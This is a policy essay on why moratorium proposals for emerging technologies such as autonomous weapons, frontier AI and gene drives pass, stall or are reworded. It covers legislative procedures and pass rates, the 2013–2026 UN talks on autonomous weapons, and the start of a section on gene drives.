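# Why Proposals for Moratoria on Emerging Technologies Pass, Stall or Are Rewritten

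## What a moratorium proposal is and the routes it can take

A moratorium halts a specified activity until a set date or until a condition is met. Governments have used moratoria on executions, commercial whaling and nuclear tests. Since 2010, campaigners, scientists and some governments have also asked for moratoria on new technologies. These include autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action; gene drives, genetic elements that pass to more than the usual half of offspring and so can spread through a wild population; heritable genome editing, which changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos used to start a pregnancy; solar geoengineering, reflecting sunlight to cool the Earth; and frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The requests have gone to national parliaments, US state legislatures, UN bodies and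 conservation assemblies. A few became law, others were adopted with softer wording, and many never reached a vote.

*Regulation of Emerging Risks* (Wansley, 2016) gives one reason to propose a moratorium early, before much is known about a technology. A US agency that wants to write a rule has to answer public comments, weigh costs against benefits and survive review in court, all of which requires information that does not yet exist for a new technology. While the agency waits, the industry consolidates and people get used to the product, so by the time the evidence is in, opponents of regulation are strong enough to block it. Wansley proposes letting agencies impose a moratorium while they run controlled experiments, then requiring them to write a rule or lift the moratorium. Wansley concedes that this works badly for catastrophic risks, where a randomised experiment may be impossible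 or unethical, and for harms that take decades to appear. Some of the harms people fear from gene drives, geoengineering and frontier AI are of these kinds.

### Bans, pauses and licences

A ban is a prohibition with no built-in end. *Germline genome editing* (Kaan, Xafis and colleagues, 2021) defines a moratorium as "a temporary suspension of an otherwise permitted activity", lasting for a fixed term or until a trigger event. By that definition, an open-ended moratorium is a contradiction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) uses the term more loosely, for a long-term moratorium on AI development that would last as long as necessary, "be that years, decades, or centuries". That is still a moratorium if its supporters can say what would end it, but for a company planning ten years ahead it may have the same effect as a ban.

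Many proposals of both kinds rest on the precautionary approach, the principle that lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against serious harm. Wansley objects that the principle gives no clear answer when a technology creates some risks and reduces others, as self-driving cars might. An end date somewhat weakens that objection, because the halt expires unless somebody renews it.

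In a voluntary pause, the people who do the activity choose to stop. In 2015, after a one-day meeting of 18 people in Napa, California, biologists published calls in *Nature* and *Science* for colleagues to hold off on editing the human germline in the clinic, as *Trust in Science* recounts. Some pauses are hard to classify. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), OpenAI delayed the release of its GPT 5.6 model in 2026 because the US government asked it to, but did so under protest.

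Under a licensing rule, a regulator approves or refuses each case instead of imposing a general halt, but if it refuses every case, the effect is a moratorium. Kaan and colleagues note that many countries already control germline editing this way, through the licences they require for fertility treatment. The US government has so far avoided this approach for AI. *The Law of Stop* describes an executive order that recognises frontier risks but does not authorise compulsory clearance before release.

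American readers may also know "AI moratorium" in nearly the opposite sense, as a pause on regulation. The R Street Institute's *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws* concerns a proposal under which states would not enforce their own AI laws for ten years.

### Four questions for reading a proposal

Moratorium proposals differ in which activity they would halt, whom they would bind, what would end the halt, and how it would be enforced. These differences can be so large that a vote for one proposal is no evidence of support for another.

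A moratorium may cover research, outdoor testing, deployment or sale. The 2015 biologists discouraged clinical use of a technique but encouraged laboratory work on it, so most researchers could carry on. Canada's Privacy Commissioner testified in May 2019 that a ban or moratorium made more sense for particular uses of facial recognition than for the technology itself (openparliament.ca, 2019). AI proposals usually distinguish between training a model, running it (inference) and adjusting it after training. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) explains that once somebody has trained a dangerous model, rules on training do little, and a government has to control who runs it.

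Some limits do not stop a technology from advancing. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines a cap on the computing power used to train a model and notes that AI would keep improving under it through better data and algorithms.

A moratorium text often binds fewer people than its headline suggests. A treaty binds only the states that join it, and a clause in a US spending bill binds a federal agency. Kaan and colleagues worry about the people who aren't bound, since researchers can move to whichever country has the loosest rules.

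Finke mainly examines how a moratorium should end, a question that had received little attention. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties in Finke's survey lists criteria for ending the whole agreement; most say how a single state may leave. For an AI agreement, Finke finds that a fixed time limit is easy to verify and has good precedent, but it tracks the danger poorly, and companies that expect it to expire can spend the halt preparing to race. Tying the end to progress in safety research tracks the danger better, but governments would find it harder to agree on whether the condition had been met, and some would see an expert panel with the power to decide as a loss of sovereignty. Finke recommends a five-year halt during which a new organisation works out the conditions for lifting it. The parties could then accept those conditions, extend the halt by two years, or let it end.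 A state could withdraw on four months' notice, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre.

Enforcement varies most. Finke assumes that states cannot switch off one another's data centres and concludes that the main reason to comply would be reputation. Kaan and colleagues have more confidence in gatekeepers such as journals, funders and fertility clinics, which can refuse to publish, fund or offer the forbidden work. They think that without some such means of enforcement, a moratorium is just another ineffectual statement of political intent.

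### Routes through a legislature

A binding text creates legal duties, while a non-binding text states a position or makes a request. The strongest binding route in a parliamentary system is a government bill. In Britain, every government bill since 1986 has passed its second reading, the first full debate on a bill, according to Parallel Parliament's *Presentation Bills (PMBs) currently before Parliament*. The harder step is persuading ministers to introduce one.

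A legislator who is not acting for the government can introduce a private member's bill, as the MP Alex Sobel did on AI. The House of Commons has three kinds. Ballot bills belong to twenty MPs chosen by lottery at the start of each session, and they get priority for debate. Any MP may introduce a presentation bill, without a speech. Under the ten-minute rule, an MP speaks for up to ten minutes in favour of a new bill, one opponent may reply, and the House decides whether the bill can be introduced. UK Parliament sets out this procedure in *Ten Minute Rule Bills*, and says in *Private Members' Bill (under the Ten Minute Rule)* that such bills are often a chance to voice an opinion "rather than a serious attempt to get a bill passed". They attract MPs because they come with a speaking slot in a full chamber on a Tuesday or Wednesday.

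After that, the bill must wait for debating time on one of 13 Fridays a session. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, describes several obstacles in its guide *Private members' bills*. Speeches have no time limit, so an opponent can talk until the day ends, and supporters need 100 MPs present to force a decision. If the House runs out of time, a single objection blocks the bill. A bill that needs new public spending also needs a resolution that only the government can move. Outright defeat is rare. Only one private member's bill faced a vote at second reading in the 2019–24 parliament.

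A private member's bill can still produce a true moratorium. In 1965 one suspended the death penalty in Great Britain for a limited period, and in 1969 Parliament made the change permanent. However, that moratorium was on a centuries-old practice, not an emerging technology.

In the United States any member of Congress can introduce a bill. It becomes law if both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it, or if Congress overrides a veto. A bill that has not become law by the end of the two-year Congress lapses. Most bills never pass either chamber. In 2021–22 the House and the Senate each passed 9% as many bills as were introduced there, according to Brookings' *Legislative Productivity in Congress and Workload* (2024).

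A rider avoids the queue for standalone bills because it is attached to a spending bill that Congress has to pass. It typically says that "none of the funds" in the bill may go to a stated purpose. Riders take this form because House rules generally keep new legislation out of spending bills but allow limits on the money, as the Congressional Research Service's *Limitations in Appropriations Measures* explains. The Antideficiency Act bars agencies from spending in breach of such a condition, according to *Congress’s Power Over Appropriations*. A rider normally expires with the fiscal year unless Congress renews it. It does not restrict private money, but it can stop private work that needs an agency's permission. *Overcoming bioethical, legal, and hereditary barriers to mitochondrial replacement therapy* reports that the rider on heritable genetic modification in the 2016 budget did this.

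Finally, a parliament or one of its chambers can pass a non-binding resolution. Members risk little by supporting one, and in many systems the government gives a formal reply.

### How often bills pass

The American counts come from the Congressional Record and the National Archives. The Congressional Record's *Final Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2024) covers 2023, and its *Final Resume of Congressional Activity* (2026) covers 2024. The National Archives' *118th Congress* lists 34 public laws from the 2023 session, and the National Archives list for the 2024 session has 240. The British figures are sums over eleven sessions in a table in *Private Members' Bills (PMBs)*, a guide from the Hansard Society, a charity that studies Parliament.

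| Kind of text | Period | Introduced | Passed or became law | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bills and joint resolutions | 2011–2022 | 70,895 | 2,056 | 2.9% | Brookings |
| US bills and joint resolutions | 2023–2024 | 16,554 | 274 | 1.7% | Congressional Record, National Archives |
| US simple resolutions (non-binding) | 2023–2024 | 2,571 | 710 | 28% | Congressional Record |
| UK ballot bills | 2010–2024 | 220 | 83 | 38% | Hansard Society |
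| UK presentation bills | 2010–2024 | 971 | 17 | 1.8% | Hansard Society |
| UK ten-minute rule bills | 2010–2024 | 806 | 5 | 0.6% | Hansard Society |

The five ten-minute rule bills that became law date from the 2014–15 session (one), 2015–16 (two), 2016–17 (one) and 2017–19 (one). The Institute for Government also counts five. None of the 254 that MPs introduced from the 2019–21 session to the 2023–24 session became law. Overall, 28% of simple resolutions, which one chamber passes on its own, were passed, but the rate was 56% in the Senate and 11% in the House. Many of these resolutions are housekeeping, so 28% overstates the chances of a resolution on a contested technology.

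Stalled moratorium bills should be judged against these base rates. If ten moratorium bills went to Congress, each with the ordinary 1.7% chance of success, and their fates were independent, the chance that all ten would fail is 0.983 to the tenth power, or about 85%. For ten bills under the ten-minute rule, it is 94%. Ten failures in a row would therefore be likely even if legislators had no special dislike of moratoria.

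Average passage rates can overstate or understate a moratorium's chances. Many bills that pass are minor. The laws of 2023 include two that named veterans' clinics and one that ordered commemorative coins for the Marine Corps, so a bill to halt an industry probably has worse odds than the average. But laws have also become fewer and longer, growing from an average of 2.5 pages in 1947–48 to 24 in 2021–22, according to Brookings. A proposal can fail as a bill and still become law as part of a larger one, and the table would list it as a failure.

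### Routes between states

Treaty bodies often decide by consensus, adopting a text only if no participating state objects. The UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva, follows this rule. The conference of the parties to the UN Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), which meets about every two years, follows it in practice. A consensus decision carries unusual weight because none of the governments present objected, including those with the technology. But any one government can block it, so drafters tend to cut text until no one objects. Kaan and colleagues warn that seeking too broad a consensus can produce a less meaningful common denominator. They add that even a full treaty may have no force in some countries until the national legislature acts on it, and that most treaties let a state leave.

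The UN General Assembly can decide by majority, with one vote for each state, so a few objectors cannot block a text there. They can still ignore it, because the Assembly's resolutions on such matters are recommendations. The 2005 Declaration on Human Cloning is an example of this limit. Kaan and colleagues observe that many of the countries that refused to support it already had scientists doing advanced research that it would have affected.

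### Five outcomes

A proposal for a moratorium can end in one of five ways. The body considering it may adopt it as proposed, adopt it in weaker words, or vote it down. The proposal may also stall without a vote, as most bills do, or be replaced by a rival text. The replacement may have the same aim. In 2018, for example, one MP's objection blocked a private member's bill against upskirting (taking photographs under people's clothing), and the government then introduced its own legislation.

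Adoption in weaker words is the hardest of the five to judge. It usually happens through reformulation, a change in a proposal's wording or legal form that lets a body adopt it or something milder. The four questions help identify what was lost. The text may still cover deployment but no longer cover research, replace a duty with a request, or lose its end condition. Whether the result is a defeat depends on the alternative. Under the consensus rule, the alternative is often no text at all, so a weak one may be the most that supporters could have won.

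A weak agreement can also be strengthened later. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer imposed no binding cuts on the chemicals that destroy ozone, because its parties were too unsure of the science and agreed to study the problem instead. The Montreal Protocol added binding limits two years later. Supporters of a diluted moratorium can point to that history. Wansley's counterargument is that time favours the industry, so a text that only promises further study may use up the years in which a real halt was possible. Finke thinks the ozone model transfers badly to AI for a related reason, which is that ozone depletion was slow and roughly linear, while AI development is fast and exponential. Finke would therefore put the restrictions in the first agreement and leave only the terms for lifting them for later.

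## Autonomous weapons: the 2013 call for a moratorium and the UN talks that followed

In April 2013 Christof Heyns, a South African law professor and the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, published a report for the Human Rights Council on what he called lethal autonomous robotics. He recommended that the Council call on all states to declare national moratoria on at least the "testing, production, assembly, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use" of these weapons. The moratoria would last until states had agreed on an international framework for the weapons. He also wanted a panel of experts to report within a year on what that framework might contain.

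Heyns's proposed moratorium covered many activities but not research, so laboratories could have carried on. Each state would have bound only itself, and nobody would have checked compliance. The advantage was that a government could declare a moratorium at once, without waiting for a treaty. But the halt would lift only when states reached an agreement, and Heyns set no deadline for one, which was the proposal's weak point.

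Heyns accepted that a machine does not kill out of fear, anger or revenge, and that in some settings it might spare civilians whom a soldier would shoot. But he doubted that a machine could tell a civilian from a fighter in a confused situation, or judge whether the civilian deaths an attack would cause were excessive. He also worried that there might be nobody to hold responsible if a machine killed unlawfully, and that leaders might go to war more readily if they risked fewer of their own troops. Above all, he objected to giving machines the power of life and death over people, however accurate they became. He wanted the halt early because governments find it hard to give up a technology once they have invested in it, much the same reason that Wansley later gave for moratoria in general.

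In the same month a group of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which asked for a permanent ban instead. When Heyns presented his report to the Council on 30 May 2013, Pakistan also wanted a prohibition. Britain replied that international humanitarian law, the rules on how wars may be fought, was sufficient, and that it would support neither a moratorium nor a ban. The Foreign Office minister Alistair Burt repeated this position to the House of Commons in June. The Council did not take up Heyns's recommendation, and no state declared the moratorium he had described.

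### How the matter reached the CCW

Several states, including France, preferred to discuss the subject in an arms-control forum, and the CCW was the obvious choice. Governments designed it in 1980 as a framework to which they could add a protocol for each troublesome kind of weapon, and in 1995 they used it to prohibit blinding lasers before any army had fielded them. The main military powers belong to it, and they had little reason to worry about the move because the consensus rule let each of them block any text it disliked.

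In November 2013, under France's chairmanship, the CCW's members agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the experts met in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and in 2016 the members set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, open to all of them. The group's first session, planned for August 2017, was cancelled because states had not paid their dues, and the group first met that November.

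In 2019 the CCW's members adopted eleven guiding principles that the group had drafted. Under these principles, humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, and humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Other principles cover legal reviews of new weapons and the risk of terrorists acquiring them. None of the eleven prohibits anything or creates a legal duty. One is that policy should not hamper peaceful uses of the technology, and another names the CCW as the appropriate forum, which suited governments that wanted to keep the issue there.

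By then many governments had moved from a total ban to a two-tier approach that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, proposed a strong version. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict. For all others, it would require human supervision and limit the types of target, the duration and area of use, and the situations in which they are used.

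France, Germany and other European states proposed a milder version in 2022. They would prohibit weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law and regulate the others. In 2024 a group including the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, Estonia and Japan submitted draft articles on prohibitions and other measures based on humanitarian law, listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. "Two-tier" therefore covered very different policies. A ban on weapons that cannot be used lawfully forbids nothing that is now legal, whereas a ban on targeting people would outlaw weapons that some armies want.

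The experts' mandate changed slowly. The CCW's members review the whole convention about every five years, and at the Sixth Review Conference in 2021 they could not agree to negotiate a treaty, although many states wanted one. They told the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". Russia then held up the group's next session, in March 2022, by objecting to the agenda. In November 2023 the members asked the group for "a set of elements of an instrument", "without prejudging its nature", meaning that the instrument could be a treaty or voluntary guidelines. A Dutch ambassador called this "a carefully crafted formula" in a speech reproduced in Netherlands and You's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*.

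That ambassador's country chaired the group from 2024, and the chair circulated what diplomats called a rolling text, a draft set of elements revised after each session. In September 2025 Brazil declared on behalf of 42 countries that the text was a "sufficient basis for negotiations", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The CCW's annual meeting that November did little more than fix dates for the next year. It lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, and delegates skipped the general debate. WILPF, a women's peace organisation that follows the talks, counted just over 40 states in favour of moving to negotiations on the rolling text at the start of the experts' session in March 2026. By the end of that week the count was over 70, after a group of African states and others joined the call.

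When the experts' last session opened on 31 August 2026, the chair reminded delegates that their task was to formulate elements of an instrument, "nothing less, but also nothing more", according to an automatic transcript from UN (2026). The chair later told the committee preparing the Seventh Review Conference that the experts had adopted their report by consensus on 4 September, according to another transcript from UN (2026). Supporters of a treaty now had an agreed document to build on, but Russia and the United States had weakened it before it was adopted.

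### Whether existing law is enough

The British answer of 2013 is still the main argument against a treaty. The United States made the fullest recent version of it in a working paper of 4 November 2026, which is summarised in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026). American officials argued that humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons, and that nobody has established that these weapons are inherently indiscriminate or cause excessive injury. They added that autonomous functions can help armies obey the law and reduce the risk to civilians, and that restrictions might "hamper responsible innovation" that protects civilians. They also argued that governments could adopt and update non-binding rules more quickly as the technology changed, without creating a separate legal regime for the countries that ratified a treaty.

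Russia also holds that existing law suffices. Its foreign ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, said it was "premature" to claim that the time for restrictions had come, EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026) reports. In a 2024 working paper, Russia argued that the experts should balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests, according to Jurist, a legal news service.

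Most governments at the 2026 conference replied that the people who wrote the laws of war did not have automated targeting in mind. The Red Cross's objection is more specific. Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds told NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that the rules presuppose a commander who ensures that force is lawful and answers for it, and that "you cannot hold a machine accountable". The United States can agree, since it accepted the 2019 principle that humans remain responsible. The dispute is over whether that principle is enough when a commander launches a weapon without knowing whom it will attack. A court may find it hard to convict someone of a war crime they neither intended nor could foresee. Existing law holds someone responsible but offers little help in that case, which is the best reason to think a new rule would add something.

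The American claim that non-binding texts are faster has less support. The CCW's eleven principles took more than five years from the first informal meeting, and they contain little that governments had previously denied. Voluntary rules still need consensus there, so the most reluctant state sets the pace. Outside the CCW, a small group of willing states could write guidelines quickly, but the guidelines would bind nobody and cover only those states, which is close to the fragmentation that American officials say they want to avoid.

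The claim about civilians is harder to settle. An automated defence system that shoots down incoming missiles probably does save lives, and few governments want to prohibit it. But its record is little guide to the effects of a drone that hunts individual people. Human Rights Watch has warned that such weapons could misidentify targets and discriminate against vulnerable groups. Better engineering might reduce those risks, but Hinds's moral objection would remain even if the error rate fell to zero. She told NPR that it is "not something that you can fix with better technology". Test data could win over some governments that worry about accuracy, but it could not satisfy the Red Cross.

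A treaty on fully autonomous weapons would not cover most current drone warfare. NPR cites UN figures that drones caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026, but it describes the drones that kill civilians there, in Ukraine and in Gaza as semi-autonomous, with a human still in control. According to activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), armies have already used drones that strike targets independently in a few instances. Supporters want the treaty in place while few armies depend on such weapons.

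### The votes in New York

Austria and other supporters of controls took the matter to the UN General Assembly in 2023 because the consensus rule does not apply there. The Assembly votes on disarmament texts first in its First Committee, where all member states sit, and again in plenary in December. The committee has adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons in each of the last four years.

| First Committee vote | For | Against | Abstaining | States voting against |
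|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The plenary adopted the 2023 text by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and the 2024 text by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. It also adopted the 2025 text. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that the 2026 figures come from the committee vote of 29 October.

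The Assembly's resolutions became more demanding. In 2023 it asked the UN Secretary-General to collect governments' views and report on them. In 2024 it arranged consultations in New York for the following year. In 2025 it called on the CCW to finish the elements of an instrument with a view to future negotiations, and in 2026 it called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations". The United States voted for the first two resolutions and against the last two. The stronger wording may be part of the reason, but the change of president in January 2025 also fits the timing.

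The committee voted 163 to 5 to ask for negotiations on "an instrument" but did not require it to be binding, so a government that wanted voluntary guidelines could vote yes. In November two EU diplomats named Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey among the states resisting binding rules in Geneva, although none of the four had voted against the resolution three weeks earlier. The Assembly also returned the negotiations to the CCW, where a single objection could block them.

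### What was on the table in November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November with three main proposals to consider. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the expert group to negotiate for 25 days over three sessions in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol that year. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, notes that the seven did not specify any particular prohibition. They proposed to build on the elements the experts had agreed in September.

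On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee handling the subject, proposed a slower timetable, under which states would negotiate for fifteen days a year in 2027 and 2028 and produce a "draft protocol" by 2028. The word "protocol" mattered because the CCW's five existing protocols, the latest from 2003, are treaties that bind the states that accept them.

The United States proposed five more years of expert work towards a non-binding instrument. Stop Killer Robots, as the campaign now calls itself, pressed for a one-year deadline. It had told governments that a mandate without a protocol as its goal would be "a meaningless waste of resources that states should reject". The Red Cross, backed by the UN Secretary-General and Pope Leo, also wanted binding rules within a year.

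None of these proposals was a moratorium, so adopting any of them would have left every state free to test, buy and use autonomous weapons during the talks. In 2013 Heyns had proposed a halt that would last until states agreed on a framework, which would have given a state that wanted to use the weapons a reason to finish it. By 2026 the negotiations were no longer tied to a halt, so such a state lost nothing by delaying the talks.

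Supporters cited several figures that measured different kinds of support. More than 70 states had accepted the experts' text as a basis for negotiations. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a count from the midpoint of the conference, which, as Jurist explains, includes states that were only open to negotiating one. The same organisation told Newsweek that 130 countries favour a binding instrument, and its director put the number of opponents at about a dozen. The figure of 98 comes closest to measuring what the conference had to decide, but under the consensus rule the number of supporters had no formal weight.

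### Five days and one night in Geneva

The talks ran into trouble before delegates could discuss autonomous weapons. The day before they opened, Løvold (2026) reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that diplomats expected Russia to challenge the long-standing practice of letting observers, including the European Union, speak. On Monday Russia blocked the agenda, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The other delegations got around the veto by meeting informally, without observers, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, an account based largely on reporting by Politico and NPR. EconoTimes notes that the UN's public draft report does not name Russia or any other state as responsible for the deadlock.

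Because the talks were closed, the fullest account of how the text changed is Magnus Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Løvold works for Lex International, a fund that supports a treaty, and writes as a disappointed advocate, but Stanciuc, Jurist and ABC News agree with him on the outcome.

Early in the week a clear majority backed Schialer's plan, and about a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. By Thursday evening every operative part of the plan was in square brackets, which mark disputed wording in UN drafts. Opponents had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". Delegates had also qualified the purpose of the future text, which would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary". This wording brought the American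 and Russian position, that existing law is enough, into the mandate before negotiations had begun.

On Friday afternoon a compromise text proposed negotiations on a "framework protocol". Few delegates seemed to know what that was, since the CCW is already a framework. Overnight the wording changed to a plain "protocol", then to an instrument that would mix binding and optional provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and then to the same mixture without the presumption.

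This mixture resembled the "hybrid document" that France had asked for, in which only some parts would bind states. Germany preferred the looser term "international instrument" to a protocol with legal force. According to Stanciuc, two EU diplomats told Politico that the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel resisted binding rules. Russia's veto therefore made these governments' opposition less visible, because they did not have to use their own vetoes.

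At about 2:00 on Saturday morning, the text still contained a commitment to negotiate and a mention of prohibitions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and delegates said quietly that its chief negotiator had no authority from Moscow to accept "negotiations" of any kind. By 3:30 the text contained neither, and negotiators announced the deal at 4:30.

The successive versions compare as follows.

| Version | What the experts are to do | What they are to produce | Legal force |
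|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate of 2021 | "elaborate" | "possible measures" | Not stated |
| Mandate of 2023 | "consider and formulate" | "a set of elements of an instrument" | "without prejudging its nature" |
| Schialer's draft, 23 October 2026 | Negotiate | A "draft protocol" by 2028 | Binding |
| Saturday 21 November, 2:00 | "negotiate" | "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Left open |
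| Adopted text | "elaborate" | "an instrument" | Left open until drafting ends |

The adopted text gives the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028. The group will recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, and the CCW's members will decide by consensus. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that in the last hours several supporters of rules, including Austria, Belgium, Brazil and Ireland, lowered their demands because they feared leaving with nothing.

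### How much the opponents won

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, and the Swiss foreign ministry called the result a "significant step forward". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but allowed that the glass might be half empty. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding text. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, complained that states had agreed to go on talking for a fourteenth year. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026), a law professor's blog post, reproduces the start of the Swiss ministry's release beside a news report that begins with the lack of agreement, and both describe the text accurately.

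The new mandate is a small advance on those of 2021 and 2023. The experts' task has moved from possible measures to elements of an instrument, and now to the instrument itself. The choice of verb matters less than the fight over it suggests. In 2014 the Human Rights Council told a working group to "elaborate" a treaty on business and human rights, but specified that it should be legally binding. The more important omission from the new mandate was "binding", which the pro-treaty states had given up before Russia forced the removal of "negotiate".

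Compared with the proposals on the table, the outcome gave the opponents most of what they wanted. The adopted wording promises no prohibition, though it gives the group two years rather than the five the United States requested and requires it to produce some kind of text. Løvold correctly concludes that Russia and the United States each kept a veto over any later move to binding rules in the CCW, but both had that veto before the conference, and every other member has it too. They did avoid having to use it openly against a finished draft.

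If pro-treaty states had refused the deal, the CCW would have had no agreed mandate on the subject, and Belgium had warned in October that failure "would significantly weaken" confidence in the forum. Stop Killer Robots had said beforehand that states should reject a mandate this weak. That would have made sense if a large group of states were ready to negotiate a treaty elsewhere in 2027, by majority vote and without Russia or the United States. The governments that softened their position evidently did not think such a group was ready, or did not want a treaty without the major military powers. Before the conference, Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute had asked states to use every route, inside and outside the CCW. Løvold now recommends moving to another forum, but two more years of CCW talks give governments reluctant to leave a reason to wait.

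### What parliaments had asked for

Some of the governments in Geneva had already received requests from their own legislators. Britain is the clearest example of a government replying formally. In April 2018 the House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence criticised the Ministry of Defence's definition of an autonomous system, which required a machine capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction". Hardly any weapon that engineers could then build met that definition, so Britain could renounce autonomous weapons without giving anything up. The committee asked the government to agree within eight months on a definition closer to other countries'. The government replied in June that the ministry had no plans to change its definition.

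The refusal is more striking because the Lords committee had asked for a definition, not a halt. A definition would not have directly restricted the armed forces, but it would have made Britain's promises about autonomous weapons apply to systems that armies might buy. In Geneva Britain kept to the line it had taken in 2013 and was among the states resisting binding rules in November 2026. A month earlier the Future of Life Institute had published a survey in which 94% of British respondents supported a treaty to control AI weapons. That poll is weak evidence of pressure on ministers, because an organisation that campaigns for such a treaty commissioned it and "control" is easy for respondents to support.

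On 12 September 2018 the European Parliament adopted a resolution, by 566 votes to 47 with 73 abstentions, urging EU governments to agree on a common position and work towards negotiations on a legally binding ban on lethal autonomous weapons. The resolution was non-binding, and EU foreign policy generally requires unanimity among governments, so one government could block a common position, much as one state can block agreement in the CCW.

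France and Germany had proposed a political declaration instead of a treaty in 2017, and they did not switch to supporting a ban after the vote. Germany's governing parties had promised to seek one in their 2018 coalition agreement, which called for a worldwide prohibition of weapons outside human control. EconoTimes reports that the EU backed an "ambitious negotiating mandate" at the 2026 conference but left the legal form open. France wanted its hybrid and Germany its "international instrument". After eight years the EU had a common position in favour of talks but had not adopted the binding ban that Parliament had requested.

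The European Parliament had more effect where it shared the power to make law. The 2021 regulation that set up the European Defence Fund bars it from paying to develop lethal autonomous weapons that lack the possibility of meaningful human control over strikes on people. The fund can still support early-warning systems and defensive countermeasures. The clause works much like an American appropriations rider, since it restricts only one source of money and member states can still build the same weapons with their own. Unlike most riders, it does not need annual renewal. It is also legally binding, whereas the Geneva talks have produced no binding agreement on autonomous weapons.

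Belgium's Chamber of Representatives passed a resolution in July 2018 asking the government to keep autonomous weapons out of the Belgian armed forces and to work for an international ban. Two years later, Belgium was still not on a Human Rights Watch list of 30 states that had called for a ban. By October 2026, however, it was one of the seven states that formally proposed negotiations on a binding protocol.

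That is the closest match in this case between a parliament's request and a government's later conduct, but it took eight years and several changes of government. Dozens of other states without such a resolution moved the same way in that time. The resolution may have helped Belgian diplomats argue at home for a stronger position, but the timing alone does not show that it did. It also did not stop Belgium from compromising on the night of 20 November, when it joined other countries in accepting a mandate with no commitment to binding rules.

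## Gene drives: the biodiversity convention and the European Parliament

When campaigners asked the CBD for a moratorium on gene drives in 2016, the engineered organisms existed only in laboratories. No army or industry depended on them yet, which should have made a halt easier to agree on than in Geneva. But the CBD also works by consensus, and the main proposed use was against malaria, which kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young children in Africa.

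### How a gene drive spreads

An ordinary gene carried on one of a pair of chromosomes passes to about half of an animal's offspring. In the most common kind of engineered gene drive, scientists insert genes for a cutting enzyme, Cas9, and for a guide molecule that leads it to one spot in the genome. In the cells that make eggs and sperm, the enzyme cuts that spot on the partner chromosome, and the cell repairs the break by copying in the inserted genes. Both chromosomes then carry the drive, so nearly all the offspring inherit it. If each carrier has two surviving offspring with a wild mate, the expected number of carriers of an ordinary gene stays at one in each generation, while a perfect drive has two carriers among the children, four among the grandchildren and eight among the great-grandchildren.

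An insect passes on the wild version only if both of its copies are wild, so in a large population that mates at random, the wild share of gene copies in each generation is the square of the previous generation's share. If a release makes the drive 1% of the copies, the wild share falls from 99% to 85% in the fourth generation, 28% in the seventh and under 1% in the ninth. An ordinary gene with no effect on survival would still be at about 1%. Real drives spread less effectively because some cells repair the cut in a way that makes the spot resistant to further cutting.

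A drive can spread even if it harms the animals that carry it. In September 2018 a team at Imperial College London reported a drive that made female malaria mosquitoes infertile. It reached every mosquito in two caged populations within 7 to 11 generations, and both populations collapsed.

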